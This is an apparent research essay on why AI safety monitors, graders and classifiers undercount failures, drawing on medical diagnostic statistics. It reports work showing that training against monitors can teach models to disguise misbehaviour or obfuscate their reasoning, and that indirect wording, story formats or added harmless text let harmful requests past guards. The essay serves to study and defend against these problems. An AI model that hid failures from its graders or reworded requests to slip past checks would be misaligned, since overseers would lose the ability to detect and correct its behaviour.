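Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when a patient's test result affects whether doctors check it against the reference standard, the best available way to tell whether the patient has the disease. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results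 in diagnostic studies*, leaving out the unchecked patients makes sensitivity (the medical term for recall) look too high and specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears) look too low.

Suppose a monitor reads a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 600 of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers read everything it flagged, and complaints from users lead them to 50 of the 400 harmful conversations it missed:

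recall among known harmful cases = 600 / 650 = 92%

true recall = 600 / 1,000 = 60%

Without the complaints, the apparent recall would be 100%. The developer can still estimate the false-positive rate quite well, because almost all of the million conversations are harmless and the reviewers have counted the false positives. But the developer's estimate of the miss rate remains wrong, at 8% when the true rate is 40%.

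This bias can also distort comparisons between monitors. Suppose a new monitor catches 300 of the 400 harmful conversations that the old one missed. If the developer tests it only on cases that the old monitor flagged, the results will include none of those 300. The joint miss rate of several monitors is especially hard to estimate from such records, because reviewers are least likely to see the conversations that every monitor misses.

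Verification bias is easy to overlook, even in medical research, where the term is established. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them. In another review, 26% of 145 studies had verification bias that their authors had not recognised. Doctors often have good reason not to give every patient the reference test, which may be invasive or expensive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels.

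Statisticians can partly correct the bias if they have checked some patients with negative results. A widely used method by Begg and Greenes applies the disease rate among checked patients to unchecked patients with the same test result. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found in simulations that such corrections work poorly when a study contains few false negatives. Live monitoring is likely to have this problem. In the example above, only about 1 in 2,500 unflagged conversations is harmful, so about two-thirds of the time a random check of 1,000 would find none and the corrected recall estimate would still be 100%.

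### What remains after training

Training against a grader changes which failures the model has left. Suppose a model has 100 distinct failures and the grader detects 85 of them. Training removes 80 of those 85 but only 3 of the 15 that the grader misses. The grader now detects 5 failures, but 17 remain, and the share it misses has risen from 15% to 71%.

Training has removed 83 of the model's 100 failures, making it much safer. But the number of failures the grader detects has fallen from 85 to 5, a 94% drop, and its recall has fallen from 85% to 29% even though the grader hasn't changed. A developer who measured the grader's recall before training could not safely use that figure afterwards.

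How misleading the grader's report is depends on how training affects the failures the grader cannot detect. The table compares four cases in which the grader reports the same 5 failures.

| Effect of training | Failures remaining | Share the grader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 80 seen and 14 unseen failures | 6 | 17% |
| Removes 80 seen and 3 unseen failures | 17 | 71% |
| Removes 80 seen and no unseen failures | 20 | 75% |
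| Removes 70 seen and 3 unseen failures, and disguises 10 seen ones | 27 | 81% |

In the last case, the model still misbehaves in 10 of the ways the grader used to recognise, but has learned to do so in a form the grader accepts. These figures count kinds of failure and do not measure how often each one occurs in use. If users rarely trigger the remaining failures, the harm may be small.

### Training against reward models and monitors

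A reward model, which scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, is also a grader. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a reward model shares a failure with the language model it trains. They used an LLM judge to find harmful answers, then checked whether the reward model also scored harmful answers highly. Where both the language model and the reward model failed, further training would reinforce the harmful behaviour.

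Their results suggest that it helps to repair the reward model before training the language model. When they trained the language model on 3,000 attack prompts with the original reward model, it gave safe answers to 86% of the prompts in HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. When they repaired the reward model first, the language model scored 91% with only 2,000 examples, so more data can't explain that improvement. With 4,000 examples, it scored 95%.

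The LLM judge that gave the final safety scores had the same instructions as the one that found the failures, so both could still have missed the same problems. Another model, ShieldGemma, had filtered the attack prompts to keep only harmful ones, so it would have removed harmful prompts that were disguised well enough to pass as harmless. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their judge's abilities limit how well the method can perform.

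Three human researchers also checked the judge's verdicts on a sample of 100 answers. They agreed with every "safe" verdict, and a second judge from another developer agreed with 98% of them. This is useful because it tests for misses directly, but the sample was small. Even if 40 of the 100 answers had "safe" verdicts, finding no errors among them would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

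The sample also came from the first search for failures, before the repair. After the repair, a second search found failures at a rate of 4.3%, down from 63.5%. Liang and colleagues considered the remaining failures different in kind, often involving more complex reasoning or ambiguous cases. A judge that was reliable on the original failures could well be less reliable on these.

Judges can also respond to features that have little to do with safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, and combining several judges' verdicts reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A model trained against such a judge could raise its score by apologising more, whether or not its answers became safer.

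More direct evidence of disguise comes from work on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that training against such a monitor can produce reasoning that contains bad behaviour the monitor can't detect. They proposed training only against monitors that see the model's output, not its reasoning, so that the reasoning remains a separate source of evidence.

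*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a chain-of-thought monitor can lose some of its value as an independent check even if the developer never trains against it. A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe as well. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces that style of reasoning. The paper offers two ways to reduce these effects.

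A developer may not notice from an overall score that training has changed what a model reveals in its reasoning. OpenAI accidentally let some graders see models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, and the affected grader was used for 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training trajectories (individual attempts at tasks). Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a hypothetical case in which a model mentions misaligned goals in 0.1% of its reasoning and training teaches it to stop. The model's score for how well monitors can read its reasoning might stay the same. Redwood Research accepts that OpenAI's staff may have read enough of the reasoning to rule this out.

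### Training on a detector or validating with it

One response is to keep a detector out of training and use it only to decide which finished models to accept. Some researchers distinguish this kind of validation sharply from training against the detector, which adjusts a model until it passes and may hide a flaw without removing it. Validation rejects a failing model without changing it.

Suppose 100 training recipes produce 20 safe models and 80 with a serious flaw. A detector passes 90% of the safe models and 10% of the flawed ones. A developer who uses it only for validation accepts 18 safe models and 8 flawed ones, so 69% of the accepted models are safe. If the developer instead trains every model against the detector until all 100 pass, and the flawed ones keep their flaws, only 20% of the accepted models are safe.

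Training can also do better than validation. If it repaired 50 of the 80 flawed models and taught the other 30 to pass, 70% of the accepted models would be safe. The developer would also discard no models, whereas validation requires almost four for each one accepted. The choice depends largely on whether training more easily removes the flaw or hides it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect measures of good behaviour, but concedes that this partly optimises for hidden misbehaviour.

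Researchers could help settle this for a given detector by training a model against it, measuring how much of the misbehaviour disappears, and then checking whether several other detectors have become worse at finding what remains. If the others still work, the developer can train against the first detector and validate with the rest. If they have become worse, holding them back gave less protection than it seemed to.

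Validation also needs some safe models to choose from. If only 1 recipe in 100 produces a safe model, only 8% of the models that the same detector accepts are safe. Recipes from one developer may well fail for the same reason, in which case trying more of them helps little. Running the same detector again may not help either, because a flawed model that passed once is likely to pass again for the same reason.

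Developers check the validation score, change the recipe and try again. This is a weak form of training on the detector, because the score guides the choice between whole models but does not directly adjust their weights. It can still produce misleading results, especially with small test sets. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that if 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

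Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 150 attacks each. All have a true attack success rate of 50%, and their results vary independently. The lowest measured rate among the 20 would average about 42%, although that version is no safer than the others. A larger test set would reduce this error, but the developer could still choose a version because the detector misses its remaining failures.

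## How errors shared by a filter and its grader distort the measured failure rate

A filter's developer needs to know how much harmful output gets past it. Each harmful output that passes is a leak, and the leak rate is the filter's miss rate. The usual test runs attacks against the system and counts the outputs that pass the filter and that a grader labels harmful. If the grader misses leaks, the measured rate will be too low, and the grader's overall accuracy does not show by how much.

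### The recall that matters

An output that passes the filter adds to the count if it is a leak that the grader recognises or a harmless output that the grader wrongly flags:

measured leak rate = (true leak rate × grader's recall on leaks) + false alarms

False alarms are harmless outputs that the filter passes and the grader flags, measured as a share of the same total. Developers usually know only the grader's overall recall, measured on a general set of harmful outputs. They can use that number in place of recall on leaks only if the grader catches harmful outputs equally well whether the filter stops them or lets them through.

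Suppose a filter stops 900 of 1,000 harmful outputs and leaks the other 100. The grader recognises 800 of the 1,000, so its overall recall is 80%. The table shows two ways those 800 could be split between stopped and leaked outputs.

| | Among the 900 stopped | Among the 100 leaks | Overall recall | Measured leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 720 recognised | 80 recognised | 80% | 8% |
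| Shared errors | 790 recognised | 10 recognised | 80% | 1% |

If the errors are independent, the developer can divide the measured leak rate of 8% by the grader's overall recall of 80% and recover the true rate of 10%. Shared errors lower the measured rate to 1%, so the same calculation gives 1.25%, an eighth of the true rate. Dividing the 1% by the grader's recall on leaks, which is 10%, gives the true rate.

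High overall recall limits the distortion only if the grader misses fewer outputs than the filter leaks. This grader misses 200 and the filter leaks 100, so the grader could have missed every leak. A grader with 95% recall would miss 50, so it would catch at least half of the leaks, and the measured failure rate would be between 5% and 10%. But if the developer then improved the filter until it leaked only 1%, the same grader could again miss every leak. As the filter improves, the grader's overall recall becomes a weaker guide to how many leaks it catches.

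A grader's false alarms can hide the leaks it misses. Suppose a test of 10,000 outputs includes 1,000 harmful ones. The filter passes all 9,000 harmless outputs but also lets through 100 harmful ones, and the grader recognises only 10 of these leaks. If the grader also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless outputs, it adds 90 false alarms. It then flags 100 outputs in total, which matches the number of real leaks, even though 90 of the flagged outputs are harmless and 90 leaks go undetected.

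The graders behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) together miss 16.4% of hazardous responses and flag 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates held everywhere, a system that never gave an unsafe response would have a measured failure rate of 37.9%, and one with a true failure rate of 10% would have a measured rate of about 42%. The benchmark therefore grades systems against a fixed reference, which removes part of the error the systems share. According to its documentation, that error may vary with the attack, the hazard and the system, in which case it does not fully cancel.

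### When the filter and the grader are the same model

If a developer uses one model as both filter and grader, with the same threshold and the same input text, the grader will miss every leak the filter missed, so its recall on leaks is zero. If it also raises no false alarms, the measured leak rate will be zero whatever the true rate is, and no correction can recover the true rate.

The developer can make the two uses differ. A lower threshold for the grader would catch leaks that the filter only narrowly passed. The developer could also give the grader the attacker's original goal, which the filter never had. Running the same model again without such changes is less likely to help.

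New instructions may not help much either. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 general-purpose and safety-specific judges. The judges could learn from new information, but they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or definition of safety differed from the one they already had. A developer who gives the filter's model a new rubric should therefore check that its verdicts on leaks actually change.

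Using a medical test as part of the standard for judging it causes incorporation bias, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this often happens when the standard is the judgement of a doctor who used the test to reach it. A related bias arises when the person reading the reference test knows the result of the test under study. Human graders could be biased in the same way if they see the filter's verdict before giving their own.

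A grader may also report zero failures for reasons unrelated to its judgement. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent whose automated quality gate reported no failures in 100 conversations. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in the same conversations. In a larger set of 220, an LLM judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests and did not receive the judge's notes. The gate was not a safety filter, but the same statistical problem applies, because a count of zero cannot be scaled up to estimate the true failure rate. The case is also a reason to read a grader's raw notes before concluding that it has a blind spot.

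Some graders refuse to judge harmful material. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the grader abstained 240 times. Of these abstentions, 197 involved attacks written in fluent text, and 152 of those attacks had succeeded. Counting abstentions as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence affected. The grader never abstained on these attacks when the guard model was the defence, because the guard model blocked almost everything before it reached the grader. The error would therefore have improved only the weaker defences' scores.

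### Imperfect reference standards

Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades, because even the best available reference standard is often wrong. Two tests are conditionally dependent if their results remain correlated among people who all have the disease, or among people who all lack it. This can happen because mild cases are hard for both tests to detect, or because the tests have a similar biological basis.

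Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive the effect on a test's apparent sensitivity, which is the share of reference-positive people whom the test also finds positive. It is the sum of two terms:

apparent sensitivity = (value if errors were independent) + (average covariance within the diseased and healthy groups) / (share of people the reference labels positive)

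The average weights each group by its share of the population. For any useful test, the first term is at or below the true sensitivity, because the reference's false positives count as misses by the test. Positive dependence makes the second term positive, which raises the estimate. The two effects can cancel, so an estimate can be right by coincidence.

The formula also applies to the 1,000 harmful outputs, with the filter as the test and the grader as the reference. Both the filter and the grader catch the output in 79% of cases, compared with 72% if their errors were independent, so the covariance is 0.07. Dividing the covariance by 0.80, the share of outputs that the grader labels harmful, gives 0.0875. The filter's apparent recall is therefore 98.75%, which is 8.75 points above its true recall of 90%.

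*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with a weaker reference. The example assumes that blood culture detects half of typhoid cases and never gives a false positive, and that a new test detects 80% of cases. If the two tests err independently, the new test's apparent sensitivity is 80%, its true value. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among people with typhoid, the apparent sensitivity rises to 96%. In that case, the new test misses 20 of every 100 typhoid patients, but blood culture reveals only 2 of those misses.

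Adding more reference tests does not always solve the problem. Storey and colleagues also tried a composite reference that required fever and a positive result on either blood culture or a second test. It greatly reduced the effect of the correlation with blood culture, but the new test's apparent sensitivity fell to 53%. At the assumed prevalence of 20%, about two in five people the composite labelled positive did not have typhoid, and the new test was correctly negative for most of them. A developer who counts an output as harmful whenever any of several graders flags it could likewise make a good filter look bad.

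Developers often care more about which of two filters is better than about the exact leak rate. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference strongly biased the difference between two tests only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not. A developer could easily create this situation by comparing a filter that shares training data with the grader to one that doesn't. If the first filter leaks 100 outputs and the grader recognises 10, while the second leaks 50 and the grader recognises 40, the developer will choose the first because it appears to leak less, although it leaks twice as much.

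### Correcting the measured rate

A standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, adjusts a measured rate for a test's known errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges, with recall and specificity estimated from a set of human-labelled cases:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

When the grader has no false alarms, as in the 1,000-output example, its specificity is 100% and the formula reduces to dividing by recall. The result is 10% if the developer enters the grader's recall on leaks, and 1.25% if they enter its overall recall.

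*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes a similar point about estimating how much content on a platform breaks the rules. If an LLM labeller does worse on content with high risk scores, error rates measured on a convenient validation set will be wrong for that content, and so will any correction based on them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reusing one validation set for several models assumes the judge makes the same kinds of error on all of them. Changing the filter can also break this assumption, because it changes which outputs get through.

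Even with the right recall, the corrected rate can be very uncertain. If a grader recognises 10 of 100 labelled leaks, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on leaks runs from about 6% to 17%. A measured leak rate of 1% could then correspond to a true rate from about 6% to 18%, a range that is still much more useful than a single estimate of 1.25%.

### Why agreement between checks can't replace labels

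Researchers use latent-class models to estimate the accuracy of several tests without a reference standard. The models treat each person's true state as unknown and infer the tests' error rates from how often the tests agree. The simplest version assumes that the tests err independently once the true state is fixed.

In the test of 10,000 outputs, with no false alarms, the filter and grader both flag 790 outputs, the filter alone flags 110, the grader alone flags 10, and neither flags 9,090. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 1.4 harmful outputs (110 × 10 / 790), but they actually miss 90. The four counts would be the same whether the 9,090 unflagged outputs were all harmless or included 90 harmful ones.

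A third check adds data, but not enough to test the model's assumption that the checks err independently. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) explains that three tests can produce eight patterns of results, which supply seven independent numbers. The model must estimate seven quantities: the prevalence of the condition, and a true-positive and a false-positive rate for each test. This leaves no information to check for dependence, so the model treats all the agreement between tests as evidence that they are accurate.

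Pepe and Janes demonstrate this with data from three hearing tests given to 666 people whose true hearing status was known. The model estimated that 54% had a hearing impairment, when the true figure was 42%. Its results also suggested that two positive tests out of three were good evidence of impairment. Diagnosing people on that basis would have wrongly labelled 42% of those without an impairment and missed 30% of those with one.

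More complex models allow for dependence, but the statistician has to choose what form the dependence takes. A National Institutes of Health summary of work by the statisticians Albert and Dodd reports that the estimates are sensitive to this choice and that the data can rarely show which form is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for studying tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, says that identifying the right form is typically very difficult even with ten tests.

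Albert and Dodd found that having true labels for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. In the 10,000-output test, a developer could have people read a random 1,000 of the 9,090 outputs that both checks passed, and would expect them to find about 10 harmful ones. If they did, the developer would estimate about 100 leaks in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 180. The interval is wide, but all of it is far above the 10 leaks that the grader found. The estimate would be too low if the human readers had the same blind spot as the checks.

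### Human labels on attack outputs

Research on jailbreaks has found large errors in the other direction, with judges marking harmless outputs as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited automated judges with 6,642 human-labelled outputs from four open-weight models. The models were responding to 100 harmful requests, sent either directly or with one of several attack methods. The judge StrongREJECT scored the outputs first, and people labelled only those it had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, they rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five were false alarms. The paper swaps the two groups' percentages, but it also reports fewer outputs at each higher level of harm, which supports the counts.

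The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the outputs, half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the output. On direct requests, for example, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time on outputs from a Llama model and 58% on those from a larger Gemma model.

False alarms matter most when an attack makes many attempts. Evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs, and one method in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. A judge that flags one harmless output in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one of those outputs even if all 10,000 were harmless. In one comparison, this method had the highest measured success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting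 several flagged outputs for each request before concluding that an attack has worked.

The near-chance accuracy probably doesn't apply to ordinary traffic. StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless output in the study, so these outputs were probably unusually hard for other judges too. The accuracy also depends on the labelling rules, which had people judge whether the model had complied with a request, even if its instructions would not have worked.

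Verification bias makes the study much less informative about leaks that a grader misses. Human reviewers did not label the outputs that StrongREJECT passed, because most would have been refusals or irrelevant text and labeling them would have used up the budget.

The correction has the same limitation. It multiplies the measured success rate by the grader's precision, so it can lower the rate but never raise it. In the 10,000-output test with false alarms, the grader flagged 100 outputs with a precision of 10%. The correction would reduce the count to 10, but the filter had leaked 100. To validate a grader on leaks, people also have to label outputs that both the filter and the grader passed.

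### Changes in writing style

A grader can miss leaks because the leaks differ in style from the outputs in its validation set. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful. Another language model rewrote the responses as bullet points, news reports or stories while keeping their meaning. Human labels for the rewritten responses agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. A separate test placed harmless text before and after each response.

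| Judge | Miss rate on original responses | Miss rate on stories | Miss rate with harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard had the lowest miss rate on the original responses, but it failed completely when the researchers added harmless text. A developer who chose a grader by its score on the original responses would therefore have picked the one that did worst on the altered ones. The original miss rates may also be too low, because the responses came from a public dataset that is older than three of the graders, and some of those graders may have been trained on it or on similar data.

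Some of the differences amount to only a few of the 50 harmful responses. WildGuard, for example, missed one of the original responses and six of the stories. HarmBench's misses rose from 6 to 18, which is stronger evidence that style matters.

Style affects the measured leak rate when one style is more common among leaks than among harmful outputs in general. Suppose stories make up 10% of all harmful outputs but 80% of a filter's leaks. With HarmBench's miss rates, a grader would recognise about 86% of all harmful outputs but only 69% of the leaks, so it would report a true leak rate of 10% as 6.9%. The error could be much larger if most leaks got past the filter because they contained a lot of harmless text, since a grader like WildGuard could report almost none of them.

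A grader's validation set should include leaks, meaning harmful outputs that got past the filter in use. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses 600 human-labelled responses to break down its grader's errors by type of harm and by target model. Developers could add a breakdown by the filter's verdict, but they would need enough leaks in the sample. If only 60 of 600 labelled responses were leaks and the grader missed 30 of them, the 95% interval for its miss rate on leaks would run from about 38% to 62%. To narrow that interval, developers would have to label more of the outputs that pass the filter.

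## Why refusals and safety classifiers miss the same indirectly worded requests

Indirect wording, which implies the aim of a request without stating it, can get a harmful request past both a model's refusals and the classifiers around it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, varied how openly harmful requests stated their aim, and recorded which versions a model answered and which ones seven other checks missed. The model and the checks all did worst on the indirectly worded versions.

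### Recall on answered requests

Developers usually score a classifier by its recall on every harmful request in a benchmark. But if the model would have refused a request, flagging it prevents no harmful answer. Karne therefore also measured recall on only the harmful requests that the model answers. The joint miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, multiplied by the share of those answered requests that the classifier misses.

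A classifier with high overall recall can still miss most of the harmful requests that a model answers. Suppose a model answers 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and a classifier flags 900 of the 1,000. Those 900 could include 90 of the answered requests or only 20, so either 10 or 80 harmful answers would reach users. The same classifier can therefore block many more harmful answers from one model than from another.

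*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts a guard model's blocks separately from the refusals of the model behind it. On 100 disguised harmful prompts, the guard blocked 28 to 30 and the model refused another 34 to 44. The model never received the blocked prompts, so these counts don't show how many of them it would have refused on its own. Measuring that requires running the same prompts without the guard.

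### Three wordings of each request

Karne took 647 harmful requests from Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and the prompt set released with the StrongREJECT judge. The original wording of each request served as its indirect, direct or blunt version, and a language model wrote the other two. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without any softening. Two LLM judges checked that the versions asked for the same thing and became more explicit at each step.

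Two people also reviewed 100 sets, each containing an indirect, a direct, and a blunt version of a request. One judged that the request stayed the same across all three versions in 97 sets, and the other in all 100. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of sets, but put all three versions in the expected order in only 38% and 33%, compared with 17% by chance. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore much more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt wording.

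Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, received each version eight times. A version counted as answered if at least one of the eight responses gave harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. These counts would be lower with only one attempt per version.

For 344 requests, Gemma refused the blunt version every time but answered a softer one. Gemma might have been right to answer if the softer versions asked for something milder, so Karne had the answers graded against the original requests. Two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 297 of the 344 requests, and two people rated nearly all of 200 sampled answers harmful.

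### What the other checks missed

Four of the seven checks were guard models, which read only the text, and the other three used Gemma's activations. A linear probe used the activations at the last token of the request, and an attention probe learned how much weight to give each token. Latent Guard compared a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set every check to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from real chatbot conversations.

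The table gives results for the indirect versions, except in the last column, which counts the flipped requests that a check missed at a level where Gemma answered.

| Check | Flagged, of all requests | Flagged, of those Gemma refused | Flagged, of those Gemma answered | Flipped requests missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
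| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every check caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it didn't, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The gap was smallest for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Its gap on indirect requests could be due to chance, but on direct requests the factor was 2.0. This guard was also the noisiest. Its scores were so close to the maximum that 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

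AUROC, a common summary score, would not have shown that the linear probe missed most of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. AUROC is the chance that a check scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on indirect requests but flagged only 21% of those that Gemma answered.

Gemma's refusals and WildGuard fail on the same requests more often than chance would predict. Across all three wordings, Gemma answered 22% of the requests and WildGuard missed 20%. If these failures were independent, about 4% of the requests would get past both, but about 10% did. Among indirect requests alone, the predicted figure was 24% and the actual figure was 28%, a much smaller relative difference. Most of the excess overlap therefore comes from Gemma and WildGuard both doing worse when the wording is indirect. The combined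 figures weight the three wordings equally, though they are unlikely to be equally common in real use.

Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In each one, the guards, taken together, caught a larger share of the requests Gemma refused than of those it answered. This suggests that the pattern isn't only due to Gemma answering milder kinds of request, which guards also tend to pass. Within a category, some requests may still be harder than others for any check to catch.

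Lowering the threshold for flagging prompts helped some guards much more than others. When Karne let each guard flag 10% of ordinary prompts, a false positive rate few developers could accept, WildGuard missed 39 of the flipped requests, while Llama Guard 3 still missed 272.

### Pairs of checks

Karne also tested all 21 pairs of the seven checks on the flipped requests, counting a request as caught if either check flagged it. At their usual thresholds, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116 requests with the same number of false positives. When stricter thresholds brought the pair's false positives back to 1%, it missed 163 requests, and no other pair did better. Averaging the two checks' scores beat the best single check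 for only one pair, which missed 133.

Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than expected if their misses were independent, but the differences were mostly small. The largest was for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which missed the same 203 requests, compared with an expected 180.

Karne concludes that stacking checks fails because they miss the same kinds of request, but the pair results suggest that the false-positive limit matters more. Even if their misses were independent, the best pair would have missed 149 requests, only four fewer than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. Two checks that share a 1% false-positive limit must each use a stricter threshold, which cancels most of the benefit of adding the second.

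The choice of test requests probably also made the overlap look smaller. Gemma answered a softened version of each of the 344 requests, so the test contained little blunt wording. If two checks both catch blunt requests and miss indirect ones, their failures are strongly correlated in a mixed set, but the correlation can almost disappear in a set of only indirect requests.

### Explicitness as a shared cue

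Karne argues that the model and the checks both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. This would be a case of shortcut learning, a term from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) for relying on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

Part of the evidence comes from activations. A model's "harm direction" is the difference between its average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and a prompt's position along that direction is its harm reading. Karne measured these readings in units of the standard deviation for ordinary prompts. In Gemma, indirect requests had an average reading of 3.1 if the model refused them and 1.2 if it answered. When softening a request flipped Gemma from refusing to answering, the reading fell by 3.8 on average. Latent Guard uses the same direction and flags readings above 2.1, so it tends to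 miss the requests Gemma answers. Readings for the flipped requests also fell inside Qwen3Guard, a separate model, by 2.1.

A lower reading could accompany a missed request without causing the miss, so Karne changed the activations directly, a technique called steering. Karne calculated the average shift in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt versions of requests, then added it while the guard read other indirect requests, leaving their text unchanged. Gemma had answered all of these other requests, and the guard had flagged 26% of them before steering. It flagged 57% with a fifth of the average shift added and 100% with the full shift. Random changes of the same size left the rate at 26% to 28%.

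Two variations suggest that the guard was responding to wording itself. The full push still raised the rate to 85% with the harm direction removed from the shift, and a shift calculated from three wordings of harmless prompts raised it to 96%. But blunt wording is probably not enough by itself, because the guard flagged only 1.4% of a separate set of harmless prompts in their ordinary wording. Blunt wording seems to add to the effect of a suspicious topic.

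Karne describes the steering result as consistent with this explanation, not proof of it. The experiment covered one guard, and removing a single direction may leave information about harm in the activations. Karne did not steer Gemma, so the evidence about its refusals comes from rewording requests and from its harm readings. Rewording clearly changed whether Gemma refused, but the versions differed in length as well as explicitness. The median indirect version was 46 tokens long, compared with 20 for direct versions and 32 for blunt ones.

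### Replications and a second cause

Karne repeated the guard tests with Qwen3-32B as the target, which answered 482 of the 647 indirect requests. Llama Guard 3 was 3.4 times as likely to catch an indirect request that Qwen3-32B refused as one it answered, but for gpt-oss-safeguard the two rates were about equal. The best guard still missed 195 of 470 flipped requests. The gap between the two rates therefore depends heavily on the guard and the target, but many requests got past both in every combination.

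Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, studied 15 open-weight models and found a more direct reason why some probes share a model's blind spots. They applied Latent Guard's method at the end of the user's request and again at the last token before the reply, where activations can already reflect a decision to refuse.

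To test whether a probe was reading that decision, they used prompts that one model refused and another answered, and measured how closely each model's probe followed that model's own choice. A score of 0 means the probes respond only to the prompt, while a direct readout of the refusal decision scores about 0.45. Latent Guard scored 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply.

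Mishra and colleagues accept that explicitness is a good explanation for what probes miss at the end of the request. A probe just before the reply partly copies the model's decision on whether to refuse, so it will tend to pass any request the model is ready to answer, however it is worded. Even so, at the same false-positive rate, Latent Guard caught 44% of reworded harmful prompts just before the reply and 23% at the end of the request, while the models' own refusals caught 32%.

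Some of that advantage comes from how the study labeled replies, which counted as refusals only if they contained certain phrases. An outside audit of 135 replies that this rule had counted as answers to harmful prompts found that only 13 gave harmful help. The probe may therefore have caught many requests that the model had in effect already declined.

### Harm words and languages

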